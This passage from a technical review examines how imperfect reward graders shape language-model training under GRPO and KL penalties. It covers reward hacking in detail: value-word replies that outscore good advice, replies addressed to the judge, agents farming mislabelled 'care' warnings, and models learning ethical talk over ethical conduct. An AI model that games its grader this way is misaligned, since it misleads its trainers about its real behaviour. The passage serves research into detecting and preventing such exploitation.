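where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Only *J* can be negative, so it alone decides whether bad replies become rarer or more common. Rad and colleagues summarise this as "rate, not fate". Given enough training, any grader with a positive *J* should lead to the same result as a perfect one.

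To test this, the researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python programs and randomly flipped unit test verdicts. The model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems before training.

| *J* | Wrongly accepted (*a*) | Wrongly rejected (*b*) | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
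| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The direction changes where the formula predicts. But training lasted only two passes through the data, and the noisier runs finished lower, so the experiment doesn't show that the noisier runs would have caught up with more training.

With a KL penalty, they would not catch up. The best policy under a penalty depends only on the ratio of reward to penalty, so multiplying the useful part of the reward by *J* has the same effect as dividing the penalty's weight by *J*. At a *J* of 0.5, the penalty is effectively twice as strong, and the policy stays closer to its starting point no matter how long training lasts.

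### How much random noise training tolerates

In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 374 programming exercises and reversed every reward in randomly chosen groups of replies. Reversing up to 20% of groups lowered performance by less than one percentage point on average, though the confidence interval at 20% includes a loss of 2.9 points. Reversing 30% lowered it by about two points. Reversing a group's rewards changes the sign of every advantage in it, so at a noise rate of *p* the average advantage is 1 − 2*p* times the true one.

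Errors in individual replies did more harm than errors that reversed whole groups. With 10% noise, the best score was 0.891 when Plesner and colleagues reversed whole groups and 0.864 when they reversed single replies, compared with 0.900 without noise. Only two runs support the middle figure. Errors in single replies scramble the order within a group, and GRPO learns from that order.

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of imperfect graders and found that this tolerance has limits. In one study, a Qwen model scored 72.0% on a mathematics test after training with the rewards reversed for 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% without noise. A Llama model in that study collapsed when 30% were reversed, where *J* is still 0.4. Of the 46 studies that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model. One Qwen model gained 21 points from random rewards, compared with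 29 from correct ones. Researchers disagree about why, but one explanation is that the model had already seen the test questions. Some of the apparent tolerance may therefore come from models that needed little information from the reward to improve.

"Random error" also doesn't describe a value classifier's mistakes well. A trained encoder gives the same text the same score every time, so all its errors are systematic by the definition above. They behave like noise only if the features behind them are too scattered or too rare for the policy to learn. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) describes such a case, in which unit tests accept some wrong programs. Gupta and Joshi report that these mistakes inflated the training reward by about 8 points but left accuracy on new problems almost unchanged, and that over 800 steps the policy didn't learn to produce more of the wrongly accepted programs.

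### Errors that depend on the text

If the error rates vary with the reply *y*, a bad reply receives an average reward of *a*(*y*) and a good one receives 1 − *b*(*y*), so training favours whatever the grader is most likely to accept. If the grader accepts one kind of bad reply 98% of the time and a typical good reply 70% of the time, training favours the bad kind, even if the grader correctly rejects most other bad replies. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that such replies tend to turn up because strong optimisation moves the policy towards text that was rare in the grader's training data, where its score is least reliable.

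The KL-penalised objective has an exact solution, which makes it possible to calculate where this leads. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, give it as

$$\pi(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\,e^{\,r(y)/\tau}$$

Here π₀ is the starting policy, *r*(*y*) is the score, and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. τ is the weight of the KL penalty, written as β in the earlier formula for the training loop. A smaller τ lets the policy move further from π₀.

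In this invented example, 60% of the starting policy's replies are good and score 0.70, and 38% are poor and score 0.20. The other 2% only string together value words, such as "Caring, compassion and kindness matter deeply", and score 0.98. The last column gives *J* for the replies the policy now produces, treating each score as the probability that the grader accepts the reply.

| τ | Good | Poor | Value words only | Mean score | *J* |
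|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 38% | 2% | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| 1 | 70% | 27% | 3% | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| 0.2 | 84% | 4% | 11% | 0.71 | −0.06 |
| 0.1 | 64% | 0.3% | 35% | 0.80 | −0.27 |
| 0.05 | 10% | under 0.1% | 90% | 0.95 | −0.28 |

The mean score rises all the way down the table. The share of good replies also rises at first, because the policy is mostly replacing poor replies. It peaks at about 84% when τ is near 0.22, exactly where *J* crosses zero. Below that, the value words replace good replies. A developer who measured the grader before training would have found a *J* of 0.46, which is safe under the theory of random error. *J* then fell because the policy changed which replies the grader had to score, even though the grader's score for any given reply stayed the same.

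Starting out rare does little to stop value-word replies from overtaking good ones. The ratio of value-word replies to good ones is (0.02 ÷ 0.60) × exp(0.28/τ), and the exponential grows quickly as τ falls. With a starting share of 2%, value-word replies overtake good ones when τ falls to 0.082, and with a starting share of 0.2%, they do so at 0.049.

The table also roughly describes a single training run. Rad and colleagues show that an update penalised only for moving away from the previous policy multiplies each reply's probability by an exponential of its advantage. Many successive updates of this kind have much the same effect as a smaller τ, so stopping early can protect the good replies, just as a stronger penalty can.

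GRPO would give different percentages. Vojnovic and Yun show that its stationary policy doesn't follow the exponential formula, because GRPO standardises the rewards and its usual penalty behaves like a different measure of distance. Removing the division by the standard deviation and correcting the penalty would restore the formula.

Systematic errors can also reach the policy without any such trick. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on preference labels with a deliberate gender bias. Ordinary reward models largely reproduced the bias, while rewards built from separately scored criteria passed on much less of it to the trained model. Changing how much a reward favoured conservative over liberal arguments also shifted the political lean of three models, even on topics left out of training. A stance grader that overrates one side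 could therefore influence what a policy writes about subjects the grader never scored. The researchers fine-tuned each model on the highest-scoring replies, which is a milder form of optimisation than reinforcement learning.

### Delay, plateau or collapse

Egashira and colleagues planted specific errors in an otherwise perfect grader and trained two small models on long sums. With the perfect grader, accuracy rose from about 20% to 90%. Random errors and systematic false negatives mostly delayed learning, but systematic false positives often did lasting damage.

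In two of the tests, the grader accepted any answer that contained a particular word. According to Gupta and Joshi, accuracy levelled off at 64.3% when the word was "Certainly", compared with 85.6% under the perfect grader, and fell to 0.6% when the word was "python". The models rewarded for "Certainly" learned to open with it and then mostly did the sum correctly, while those rewarded for "python" wrote something like a program and made up its output.

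Egashira and colleagues explain the difference with the *conditional advantage* of a pattern *t*:

$$C(t) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,A^{*}(y)\;\big|\;y \text{ contains } t\,\big]$$

*A*\*(*y*) is the advantage that reply *y* would get from a perfect grader, and *C* is its average over the replies that contain the pattern. *C* is positive if replies with the pattern are better than average. The idea was tested on many three-word phrases, with a separate training run for each. Rewarding a common phrase with a negative *C* led to collapse. Rewarding a common phrase with a positive *C* led to a plateau, because once every answer contained the phrase, all the rewards were equal and nothing was left to learn. Rare phrases with a positive *C* could spread along with the correct answers, while those with a negative *C* died out.

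For the exhausted daughter's chatbot, the effect of rewarding a phrase like "your poor mother" would depend on what else is in the replies that contain it. If those replies usually also give sound advice, training may stall once every reply has the phrase. If they usually offer only sympathy, rewarding the phrase teaches the policy to leave out the advice.

In another test, the grader accepted sums that were slightly wrong. When it accepted errors on both sides of the true answer, accuracy levelled off. When it accepted errors on only one side, the grader made fewer mistakes at the start, but the result was worse, probably because this pushed all the answers the same way. The same may apply to stance, so a grader that overlooks a mild slant to the left could do more harm than one that overlooks a mild slant in either direction.

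The rare, harmful phrases died out, while the value words in the other example rose from 2% to 90%, for two reasons. First, a correct sum earned the full reward with or without the phrase, so adding the phrase could never earn more, whereas the value words outscored good replies by 0.28. A trick can outscore good replies whenever the reward is a classifier's raw score. Second, the exponential formula gives the end point of training, but in a real run the model has to produce a trick before it can learn it. About 15% of groups of eight replies contain a trick that appears in 2% of replies, but almost none contain one that appears in one reply in 100,000.

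### Which error the policy learns first

In *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (November 2026), Lyu, Zhao and Qin tested whether a developer can predict which trick a policy will find. They call the rate at which the starting policy produces a pattern its *propensity*. The pattern's *exposure* is its propensity multiplied by the grader's false-positive rate on it, expressed as the expected number of false rewards per training step.

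With 256 replies per step, as in their experiments, a stock phrase that appears in 4% of replies and that the grader wrongly accepts 30% of the time would produce about 3.1 false rewards per step. A string of value words that the grader wrongly accepts 95% of the time, but that appears in only 0.3% of replies, would produce about 0.7. The stock phrase should therefore spread first, even though the grader is much better at rejecting it.

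The graders in the study were language models that judged whether an answer to a mathematics problem matched the reference answer. Lyu and colleagues examined 14 kinds of reply that judges sometimes accept even though they don't solve the problem, such as bare symbols, unsupported claims to be correct, and instructions addressed to the judge. Their policy, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, wrote only 19 of these in 174,760 replies on its own, so they added each kind to its fine-tuning data at a rate of 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0%. They rotated the rates between runs so that the policy's tendency to write each kind didn't depend on what the judges accepted.

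They then did 36 main GRPO runs with seven judges and no KL penalty. They counted a pattern as exploited when the share of wrong but accepted replies showing that pattern rose by at least five percentage points and stayed there at the next evaluation. This happened in 12 runs.

| Measure taken before training | Runs in which it ranked the first exploited pattern highest (of 12) |
|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 |
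| False-positive rate | 6 |
| Propensity | 2 |

In five of the 12 runs, the first exploited pattern had neither the highest propensity nor the highest false-positive rate. Lyu and colleagues also ran six tests with only two patterns each, chosen so that the pattern with higher exposure had either the lower propensity or the lower false-positive rate. In all six, the model exploited the pattern with higher exposure first.

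It also predicted when a pattern would take hold. In the main runs, a pattern had earned between 234 and 804 rewards by that point, so doubling the exposure roughly halved the time it took. A judge's overall accuracy was much less informative. One judge, a fine-tuned version of another, was more accurate than the original (97.9% against 93.3%), yet policies exploited it in all three of its runs on hard problems and exploited the original in only one.

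Exposure predicts which pattern the policy exploits first, but not which ones it exploits later. In several runs, a second pattern replaced the first, and the judge always accepted the second more often. Early in training, a pattern competes with the policy's ordinary replies, so how often it appears matters a lot. Once the first pattern appears in most replies in each group, another can gain only if the judge accepts it even more often and the policy still produces it sometimes. The highest-scoring reply then ends up dominating, as in the table of value words.

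### Hard prompts make a trick worth more

All the exploitation in the main runs took place on hard problems, which the policy had solved only once or twice in eight attempts before training. GRPO's arithmetic offers an explanation. If the grader accepts a share *q* of the eight replies in a group, the average reward is *q*. The sample standard deviation, which divides by 7 instead of 8, is √(8*q*(1 − *q*)/7). Each accepted reply therefore has the advantage

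$$A = \frac{1-q}{\sqrt{8q(1-q)/7}} = \sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

The advantage of an accepted reply is about 2.5 when the grader accepts one reply in a group of eight and 0.54 when it accepts six. A trick that is the only accepted reply therefore changes the policy more than four times as much as one that is among six. At the start of the runs, the judges that proved vulnerable accepted about a fifth of the replies to hard problems and almost two-thirds of those to easy ones, so an accepted trick had about 2.6 times the advantage on a hard problem as on an easy one. The hard and easy problems also came from different sources, which may explain part of the difference.

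Dropping the division by the standard deviation would weaken this effect but not remove it. *Can Language Models Learn to Reject Their Own Bad Reasoning Steps?* (2026) points out that the division scales advantages in a group with one success in eight by about 1.5 times as much as in an evenly split group. Without it, the two advantages above would be 0.875 and 0.25, so the lone trick's advantage would still be 3.5 times the other, compared with 4.6 times in standard GRPO.

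The judge also has to accept a pattern more often than it accepts the policy's ordinary replies, or the pattern's average advantage isn't positive. In one run, a pattern with a 30% false-positive rate didn't become more common, because the judge already accepted 26% of all replies.

With a value grader, a prompt is hard if the grader rarely detects the value in the replies. Few replies to a question about tax forms will score high for care, so a reply that adds a tender phrase might be the only one in its group to earn a reward. Most prompts may be hard for a value as rare as humility.

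### From mathematics judges to value graders

Parts of this account should apply to any grader. A policy that learns from its own samples can pick up a trick only if it sometimes produces the trick and the grader sometimes rewards it, so how often each happens must matter. The formula for the advantage holds for any yes-or-no reward in a group of eight.

The prediction is untested for value graders, whose raw scores often serve as the reward. For these graders, the natural equivalent of exposure would be a pattern's propensity multiplied by the difference between its average score and the average score of all replies. Lyu and colleagues tried a similar measure, but only with judges that answered yes or no. Their measure subtracts the judge's usual acceptance rate, and it also ranked the first exploited pattern highest in all 12 runs.

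False positives are also harder to define for values than for mathematics. In the mathematics study, a trick replaced the whole answer, and a program could check that the answer was wrong. Value words usually appear in a reply that may also contain good advice, so somebody has to decide whether the reply deserves its score. People often disagree about this, as the labels for the training corpora show.

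Another important difference is how often the policy produces the patterns on its own. Lyu and colleagues had to plant their patterns because the policy almost never produced them. Chatbots already write sympathetic openings and talk about respect and fairness, so the relevant patterns could appear often from the first training step. Larger policies may also find tricks that nobody thought to list. Lyu and colleagues' runs had no KL penalty, and adding one might delay or prevent some of the exploitation.

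The experiments closest to value grading use judges that score open-ended replies against a rubric. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a test environment in which researchers add known biases to such judges. Gupta and Joshi report that policies exploited six of eight biases, after 68 to 478 training steps, and took longer to exploit those less closely tied to the task. A policy might find a bias towards moral vocabulary early, because that bias is very closely tied to the task of expressing a value.

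### Good replies that the grader rejects

Random false positives have usually harmed training more than random false negatives. In the Python experiment, which included two graders with a *J* of 0.3, training with the one that made only false negatives gave a result 1.4 points better. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) reports a similar result for mathematics with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Wrongly rejecting 10% of correct answers lowered GRPO's average score from 48.4 to 47.8, while wrongly accepting 10% of incorrect ones lowered it to 46.8.

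This ordering may not hold for a policy that is already good at its task. In the formula from Rad and colleagues, learning speed depends on *J*/σ. When 13% of replies are correct, as in the Python experiment, σ is about 0.19 for the grader with only false negatives and 0.44 for the one with only false positives, so learning is initially about 2.3 times as fast with the first. When 87% of replies are correct, the two figures swap, and false negatives slow learning more. Many chatbots already express care in most of their replies to somebody in distress, so random false negatives could slow their learning more than random false positives.

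Systematic false negatives change what the policy writes, because it learns to avoid whatever the grader rejects. In an extreme test, Egashira and colleagues made their grader reject every correct answer written in English. One of the two models switched to Chinese, and the other inserted repeated English words that confused the language-identification program. Both then learned to do the sums, although more slowly than with a perfect grader.

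A sum has the same answer in any language, so the models lost nothing that mattered to the task. But when a classifier grades replies for values, the form it rejects may be the useful part. The warm reply to the exhausted daughter scored 0.91 for care, and the practical one with the phone number scored 0.22. If both were equally likely before training, the exponential formula with τ at 0.1 makes the warm reply about 1,000 times as likely as the practical one. A check of the policy's new replies might find nothing wrong, because the warm ones are caring. Only a comparison with replies from before training would show the loss.

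False negatives can be common even where answers are easy to define. *TinyV* (2025) reports that 38.5% of the answers one mathematics checker marked wrong were correct. Repairing such errors raised the trained model's score from 51.8 to 54.5, according to Gupta and Joshi. *TinyV* also reports that models trained on questions with easily checked answers did poorly on questions whose answers are hard to check. Similarly, a policy trained on prompts where care takes a familiar form may learn little about prompts where care takes an unfamiliar form.

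GRPO narrows the range of good replies even if the grader accepts them all. In the model by Rad and colleagues, a style of good reply becomes more common only if its share of the good replies is larger than the sum of the squared shares. With three styles at 50%, 30% and 20%, that sum is 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38, so the first style grows and the other two shrink. False negatives can change which style survives. If the grader detects care only in the third style, that style will survive even though it started with the smallest share.

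## Evidence that trained models exploit value graders

A model exploits its grader if training raises the grader's score while an independent measure of the same value stays flat or falls. Researchers have to take both measurements before and after training, because the grader may have overrated the model's replies from the start, which would show only that the grader was wrong.

When people and the grader score replies on the same scale, the size of the problem is

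$$E = (\bar g_1 - \bar g_0) - (\bar h_1 - \bar h_0)$$

Here *g* is the grader's average score, *h* is the average human rating, and 0 and 1 stand for before and after training. An error of the same size before and after training cancels out. The figures below are invented.

| Outcome | Grader's score | Human rating | *E* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real improvement | 0.52 → 0.80 | 0.50 → 0.77 | 0.01 |
| Error present from the start | 0.70 → 0.71 | 0.50 → 0.50 | 0.01 |
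| Real but overstated improvement | 0.52 → 0.95 | 0.50 → 0.62 | 0.31 |
| Exploitation | 0.52 → 0.95 | 0.50 → 0.48 | 0.45 |

The second measure also has to make different mistakes from the first. Scoring new prompts with the same classifier doesn't meet this condition, and a second classifier trained on the same labels meets it only partly. Training can also reduce some other ability, such as accuracy on a general test, but that loss isn't exploitation in itself.

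Much of the evidence on value graders does not meet this standard. The dialect errors in reward models existed before any policy was trained on those models. Dognin and colleagues measured their five chatbots only with the classifiers that had rewarded them. Hedging is a plausible shortcut under a stance reward, but Phan and colleagues report no training run that isolates it. The political reward for GPT-2 comes closer to the third row, since the classifiers recorded a much larger fall in bias than readers noticed.

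### Warnings that count as care

The most direct case comes from the text adventures in which Hendrycks and colleagues tested their moral classifier. *Patronus* (Sagar, 2026) replaced that classifier's single judgement of immorality with separate labels for the five moral foundations. Sagar gave the language model Qwen3-14B a description of each morally relevant event in five of the games and asked which virtues or vices it involved. The model labelled each event three times, and the majority answer became the final label.

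As in the earlier policy shaping, the program adjusts the agent's estimate of each command's value, this time using the labels of the situation the command would lead to:

$$Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma \sum_i w_i\,(\text{vice}_i - \text{virtue}_i)$$

The labels are 0 or 1, γ is 10, and the weights *w* add up to 1. Vices lower the estimate and virtues raise it. Sagar took three sets of weights from the average questionnaire answers of American liberals, moderates and conservatives. The moderate agent's weight for care is 0.237, so a care label adds 2.37 to a command's value.

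In *Enchanter*, one of the games, a player who tries to walk into a dangerous place is blocked and gets a warning, for instance about quicksand. Qwen consistently labelled these warnings as care, although they come from the game and the player has only headed for danger. Sagar argues that the right label was harm. For the moderate agent, the care label added 2.37 and a harm label would have subtracted 2.37, so the mistake shifted the command's value by 4.74. Because the player stays in the same place, the agent can presumably try the move again and collect another care point.

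| Agent | Added per care label | Care points, all five games | Care points without *Enchanter* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 1.95 | 1.84 | 0.0023 |
| Moderate | 2.37 | 2.65 | 0.0025 |
| Liberal | 2.62 | 2.07 | 0.0030 |

Nearly all the care points came from *Enchanter*. The game has about 19 of the 31 care labels, according to the shares Sagar reports, which is far too few to explain a ratio of several hundred to one in points. The agents must have triggered the mislabelled warnings repeatedly. Sagar's logs confirm this for the moderate agent, whose care score jumped in the runs that began about a fifth of the way through the game.

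An agent trained only on game points, which serves as the baseline for ordinary behaviour, collected 0.01 virtue points for each 1% of a game completed. An agent with equal weights for all five foundations collected 0.07. The same labels scored both agents, so the faulty labels were there from the start, but an agent with no incentive to seek them out rarely ran into them. The advantage in virtue disappears when *Enchanter* is excluded. Together with Sagar's own reading of the warnings, this evidence comes close to meeting the standard for exploitation.

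The gap between the moderate and liberal agents is more striking but weaker evidence. The liberal agent got a larger bonus for each care label than the moderate agent, yet collected fewer of them. Reward size can't explain this, so the gap probably comes from chance differences in what each agent explored. Without *Enchanter*, the agents rank in the order of their weights, but the differences are less than a thousandth of a point.

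The labels also reduced vice. Without *Enchanter*, the agent with equal weights collected 0.02 vice points per 1% of progress, compared with 0.06 for the agent trained only on game points. The same agent both improved and exploited the labels, but the total score doesn't show this. Over all five games, its virtues exceeded its vices by about 1.3 points at the end of training, while the comparison agents ended more than two points below zero. This positive balance must come from the mislabelled warnings, because without *Enchanter* virtue falls almost to zero and some vice remains. Sagar, however, takes the balance as a sign that the method encourages virtuous actions.

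Sagar's consistency test would not have revealed the error in the labels. The three labelling runs agreed almost perfectly, with Gwet's AC1 coefficients between 0.85 and 0.995, where 1 is complete agreement. For care, the category with the error, the coefficient was 0.98. Three runs of one model tend to repeat its mistakes, and AC1, like PABAK, stays high when a label is rare. Sagar then checked 150 of the labels by hand, fully accepting 106 (70.7%), partly accepting 15 and rejecting 29.

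Sagar was the only person who checked the labels, so it is unclear how many a second reader would have accepted. The experiment covers five games, and the agents completed about 6% of a game on average. Some comparisons rest on very little data. For example, all five games together contain one sanctity label, so the finding that the conservative agent collected the most sanctity depends on a single event. The experiment also used the same labels to steer the agents and to measure the results, including the fall in vice. The only evidence independent of those labels comes from reading the logs, and it covers a single flaw.

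The experiment also made exploitation unusually easy. The program adds the bonus at the moment of choice, so the agent doesn't have to discover by trial and error that warnings bring a bonus. In Lyu and colleagues' terms, exposure was high because the game readily produces warnings and the labels always rewarded them. A chatbot would have to find an overrated phrase by itself, though it has far more options than an agent limited to the events scripted in a decades-old game.

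### A judge for moral reasoning

In the next group of experiments, models were rewarded for the reasoning behind a decision. Singh (2026), in *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?*, extended the prisoner's dilemma training by Tennant and colleagues to three larger models. Each model played against an opponent that copies its last move, and was trained with PPO on a reward equal to the points it won plus half of a second score. The second score came from a fixed rule about moral actions in one version and from Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the other. Claude graded the model's reasoning from 0 to 4 on whether it followed a duty-based theory, was sound and supported the chosen action, with a penalty for gaming the task. Singh did not check these grades against human judgements.

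The table shows results for the largest model, Gemma-2-27B. ETHICS accuracy is the share of 200 yes-or-no moral questions the model answered correctly. The scenario score measures harm, deception and similar faults in the actions the model chose in 30 short stories, so lower is better. The last column shows how much that score worsened when hostile instructions in the prompt pressed the model to abandon its moral aims.

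| Reward | ETHICS accuracy | Scenario score | Worsening under pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 78.0% | 0.048 | 0.162 |
| Game points only | 77.5% | 0.046 | 0.153 |
| Points and rule for actions | 66.5% | 0.035 | 0.032 |
| Points and judged reasoning | 66.5% | 0.032 | 0.031 |

Both moral rewards made the model much harder to lead astray, but with each one it answered 23 fewer of 200 questions correctly. It still gave clear yes-or-no answers, so the drop reflects different judgements rather than garbled output. The two smaller models lost no accuracy, and Gemma-2-9B's rose from 81.0% to 83.5% with the judge's reward.

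The loss was just as large when no judge took part, so it doesn't seem to fit the fourth row of the table of outcomes, in which a model learns to please a judge while its moral judgement gets worse. In a later set of runs, Singh found that the rule for actions would have given a reward in only 10 of 3,040 games or samples, because the model already cooperated in more than 95% of rounds. Accuracy again fell to about 67%. It is hard to see how a model could have exploited a reward it almost never received, so something else about the training probably changed its answers.

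Singh reports the judge's average score for each model but gives no comparison of that score with human ratings before and after training. The experiment therefore can't show exploitation even if it took place. Singh names three ways in which it could have:

- The model may have learned surface features that the judge rewards, such as length, hedging or the names of ethical theories, without choosing differently.
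- It may have moved towards Claude's moral views instead of people's.
- Its moral language may have improved faster than its conduct.

A control experiment shows that these explanations are incomplete. Singh trained the 27-billion-parameter model with random rewards in the same range as the judge's and tested it on 205 scenarios, with five repetitions. Under pressure, its scenario score worsened by 0.168, compared with 0.175 for the original model and 0.030 for the model trained with the judge's reward. Some of what the judge rewarded must therefore have affected the model's choices, not only its wording. But Singh's group wrote the scenarios and scored the possible actions themselves, without measuring how well the scorers agreed. Singh also didn't test a different structured reward with no moral content, which might have had a similar effect.

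Singh does claim reward hacking for a much smaller model, with 2 billion parameters. The judged reasoning gave this model less protection than the rule for actions did, and Singh concludes that the model learned to talk ethically instead of acting ethically. But the judge's scores for this model barely varied, with a standard deviation of 0.01. A model exploits a judge by raising its score, and scores this uniform provide almost no signal for learning to do that. The more cautious reading is that the judge couldn't tell the model's replies apart.

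### A model that judges its own arguments

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues provide better evidence that a policy moves towards its grader's preferences. They rewarded a small Gemma model based on its own judgment of which of two moral arguments was better. The model also became more consistent, though the reward did not directly target consistency.

The study tracked about a hundred features of style and grammar, and estimated how strongly each was associated with higher reward among answers to the same dilemma. Features associated with higher reward tended to become more common during training (the correlation between a feature's association with reward and its change in use was 0.61). Among the features that changed in every training run and had a clear link to reward, 82% moved in the direction associated with higher reward. The use of words such as "must" rose by about one standard deviation,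 but only by about a quarter of a standard deviation after adjusting for the length of answers.

Some changes in style went against the reward. Bullet points became more common, though the judge slightly disfavoured them. Answers grew from 780 to 1,078 words despite a length penalty. The penalty compared each answer with the others in its group, so it didn't discourage growth they all shared. A grader's preferences are therefore only one influence on a policy's style, so a change in style doesn't by itself prove that the grader caused it.

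The lack of a matching gain in moral judgement doesn't depend on the model's own scoring. A larger model that took no part in training also judged that the trained model accepted users' framing more often, by 4.3 percentage points. Accuracy on the fables fell, and measuring it requires no judge because each fable has a fixed answer.

These results resemble exploitation, but there is no evidence for the first half of the standard. Each argument's reward depends on how it fares against seven others by the same model, so the average reward doesn't measure progress. If all eight arguments improve, they still win and lose against each other. To measure progress, a fixed judge would have to compare arguments from before and after training, and De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues didn't train any model against a fixed judge. Nobody asked people to read the trained model's arguments either. The arguments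 may have improved, in which case the experiment shows that arguing well doesn't improve moral judgement, or they may only have come to match the judge's preferences.

Another of their results makes it harder to attribute the trade-off to training. They put four selected examples in the original model's prompt, without training it. Reversing the options then changed its verdict in 2.1% of ambiguous dilemmas, compared with 6.6% after training. But it accepted the user's framing in 29.0% of posts, compared with 5.2% without the examples and 7.5% after training. A model that has to reach a verdict may adopt the most readily available premise, which is usually the user's.

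The experiment also shows that testing a judge only on human writing can point developers to the wrong weakness. On arguments written by people, the judge's overall verdict agreed most often with its verdict on rhetoric. On the policy's own arguments, the overall verdict correlated most strongly with the verdict on dialectic, or how an argument deals with opposing views (0.94), and least with the verdict on rhetoric (0.53).

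### A rater told to ignore value names

The obvious way to exploit a value grader is to name the value it scores. A chatbot could write "this respects your commitment to benevolence" and offer nothing else. In *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026) used a prompted GPT-4o-mini to score replies from 1 to 6 on each of the 19 Schwartz values. They instructed it never to raise a score just because a reply names the value, and to look for recommendations, actions and reasons that reflect the value.

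The aim was to give people advice that fits their priorities. The researchers selected 152 varied profiles from the questionnaire answers of 959 Americans and used language models to write 1,501 dilemmas in which two values conflict. For each dilemma and profile, the system picked the two relevant values that the person ranked highest. It then steered Llama 3.1 8B towards them by naming and defining the values in the prompt, adding numbers to the model's internal activations, or loading small sets of extra parameters trained on pairs of replies. The last method used DPO, which trains a model to prefer one given reply to another without a grader scoring new text.

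Poole and Jahanbakhsh used the rater to score finished replies, not to train the model, so their study can't show a policy exploiting it. They also used it, together with a judge of logical quality, to choose how strongly and at which layers to change the activations. Picking the highest-scoring of several settings is a mild form of optimisation and may favour settings whose replies the rater scores too highly.

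Steering worked well according to the rater's scores. The correlation between a person's ranking of the relevant values and the ranking of those values in the reply rose from 0.13 for the original model to 0.37 with the prompt, and to 0.52 with both the prompt and the extra parameters. Poole and Jahanbakhsh then asked 51 people to rate how strongly replies emphasized particular values.

| Values in the reply | Original model | Steered with the prompt | Change |
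|---|---|---|---|
| The two target values | 4.44 | 4.62 | +0.19 |
| Other relevant values | 3.99 | 4.00 | +0.01 |
| Irrelevant values | 3.23 | 3.24 | 0.00 |

People noticed a small change in the intended direction, and only for the intended values. The original replies already scored 1.21 points higher on the target values than on the irrelevant ones, and steering added 0.19 (*p* = 0.031). Both groups of replies came from the same dilemmas and the same kinds of target, so they can be compared as before and after. The result shows that the rater was detecting something readers could also see.

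Across 3,060 ratings, the rater's scores had a correlation of 0.48 with the human scores, which is respectable for a task on which people agree only moderately. A policy trained on the rater's scores would still have plenty of room to raise them without earning higher human ratings, because most of the variation in those scores is unrelated to how people rated the same replies. Some of this mismatch is random disagreement between readers, and the study can't show how much of the rest depends on features that a policy could learn.

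The human ratings also leave out the replies that matter most for this question, which are those from the models that had extra training. People compared the original model only with the prompted one. Poole and Jahanbakhsh give two reasons. The prompt had the weakest effect on the rater's scores, so they expect agreement to be at least as good for stronger methods. They also wanted to avoid style changes from fine-tuning, which could affect the ratings. The second reason undermines the first, because if fine-tuning changes style in ways that influence a rater, agreement on prompted replies doesn't guarantee agreement on replies from fine-tuned models.

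People did rate a trained model for logical quality, and the automatic judge differed from them in the opposite direction to exploitation. In the sample that people rated, the judge's average score fell from 3.97 for the original model to 3.41 for the model with the prompt and extra parameters, while the human ratings fell only from 4.10 to 3.88. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suspect that the judge marks down advice based on personal ambition or status, although it is instructed to disregard the stance. With prompting alone, it gave such replies 3.68, compared with 3.86 for replies that favoured care for others or social order.

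If that explanation is right, a policy rewarded by this "logic" judge could raise its score by recommending kindness, whatever the quality of its reasoning, though nobody has trained one to test this. The judge's instructions contain a safeguard much like the rule about value names, so this case also shows that writing a rule into a prompt doesn't ensure that a grader follows it. Poole and Jahanbakhsh did not measure how often their value rater broke its rule.

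### Training without a human check

A run with a value evaluator as the reward does exist. *BaseAlign* is a method for moving a language model towards a chosen profile of Schwartz values, and *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an extension of it. The researchers used PPO to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big|\,x^{*} - M(p, r)\,\big|$$

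Here *M*(*p*, *r*) is the list of value scores that a language model gives to reply *r* to prompt *p*, and *x*\* is the target profile, computed from people's choices between replies. For each value, the target is the score as close as possible to those of the preferred replies and as far as possible from those of the rejected ones. Because the same evaluator scored both those replies and the policy's, only errors that vary with the text matter, as with the summaries by Lei and colleagues.

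The evaluator, ValueLlama, matched psychologists' judgements with about 90% accuracy on values it hadn't seen in training. That test used short statements extracted from longer text. It doesn't establish how accurate ValueLlama remains when a policy is trained to get particular scores from it.

The researchers judged the trained models by their helpfulness and harmlessness. With the ten Schwartz values as the target, the models scored 2.13 for helpfulness and −1.40 for harmlessness. An earlier run with a different grader, built only for Schwartz values, scored 2.15 and −1.52. Changing the grader made little difference to helpfulness, but neither score measures whether the replies express the target values. A model could use suitable vocabulary to make the grader record a match, and be just as helpful as one that gives advice based on those values.

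There appears to be no published experiment that trains a language model against a moral-foundations or Schwartz classifier and then asks people whether its text expresses the value more than before, though one may exist because the work is scattered across several fields. Each study described here did only part of this. Dognin and colleagues and the extension of BaseAlign trained a policy on value scores without asking readers about the values, while Poole and Jahanbakhsh asked readers but never used their rater as a reward. Nobody seems to have measured how often a chatbot trained on a care classifier still gives practical help, such as giving an exhausted daughter the phone number of the respite service.

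## Checks and repairs before, during and after training

A developer can look for a grader's mistakes before training, limit the damage while the policy learns, and measure what the policy has learned afterwards. Researchers have tested most of these remedies on mathematics, programming or factual questions, where they can check the answers. None of the experiments below used a value classifier as the training reward. The experiments show how a remedy works, but its effect on a reward for care could be larger or smaller.

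### Sampling the starting policy

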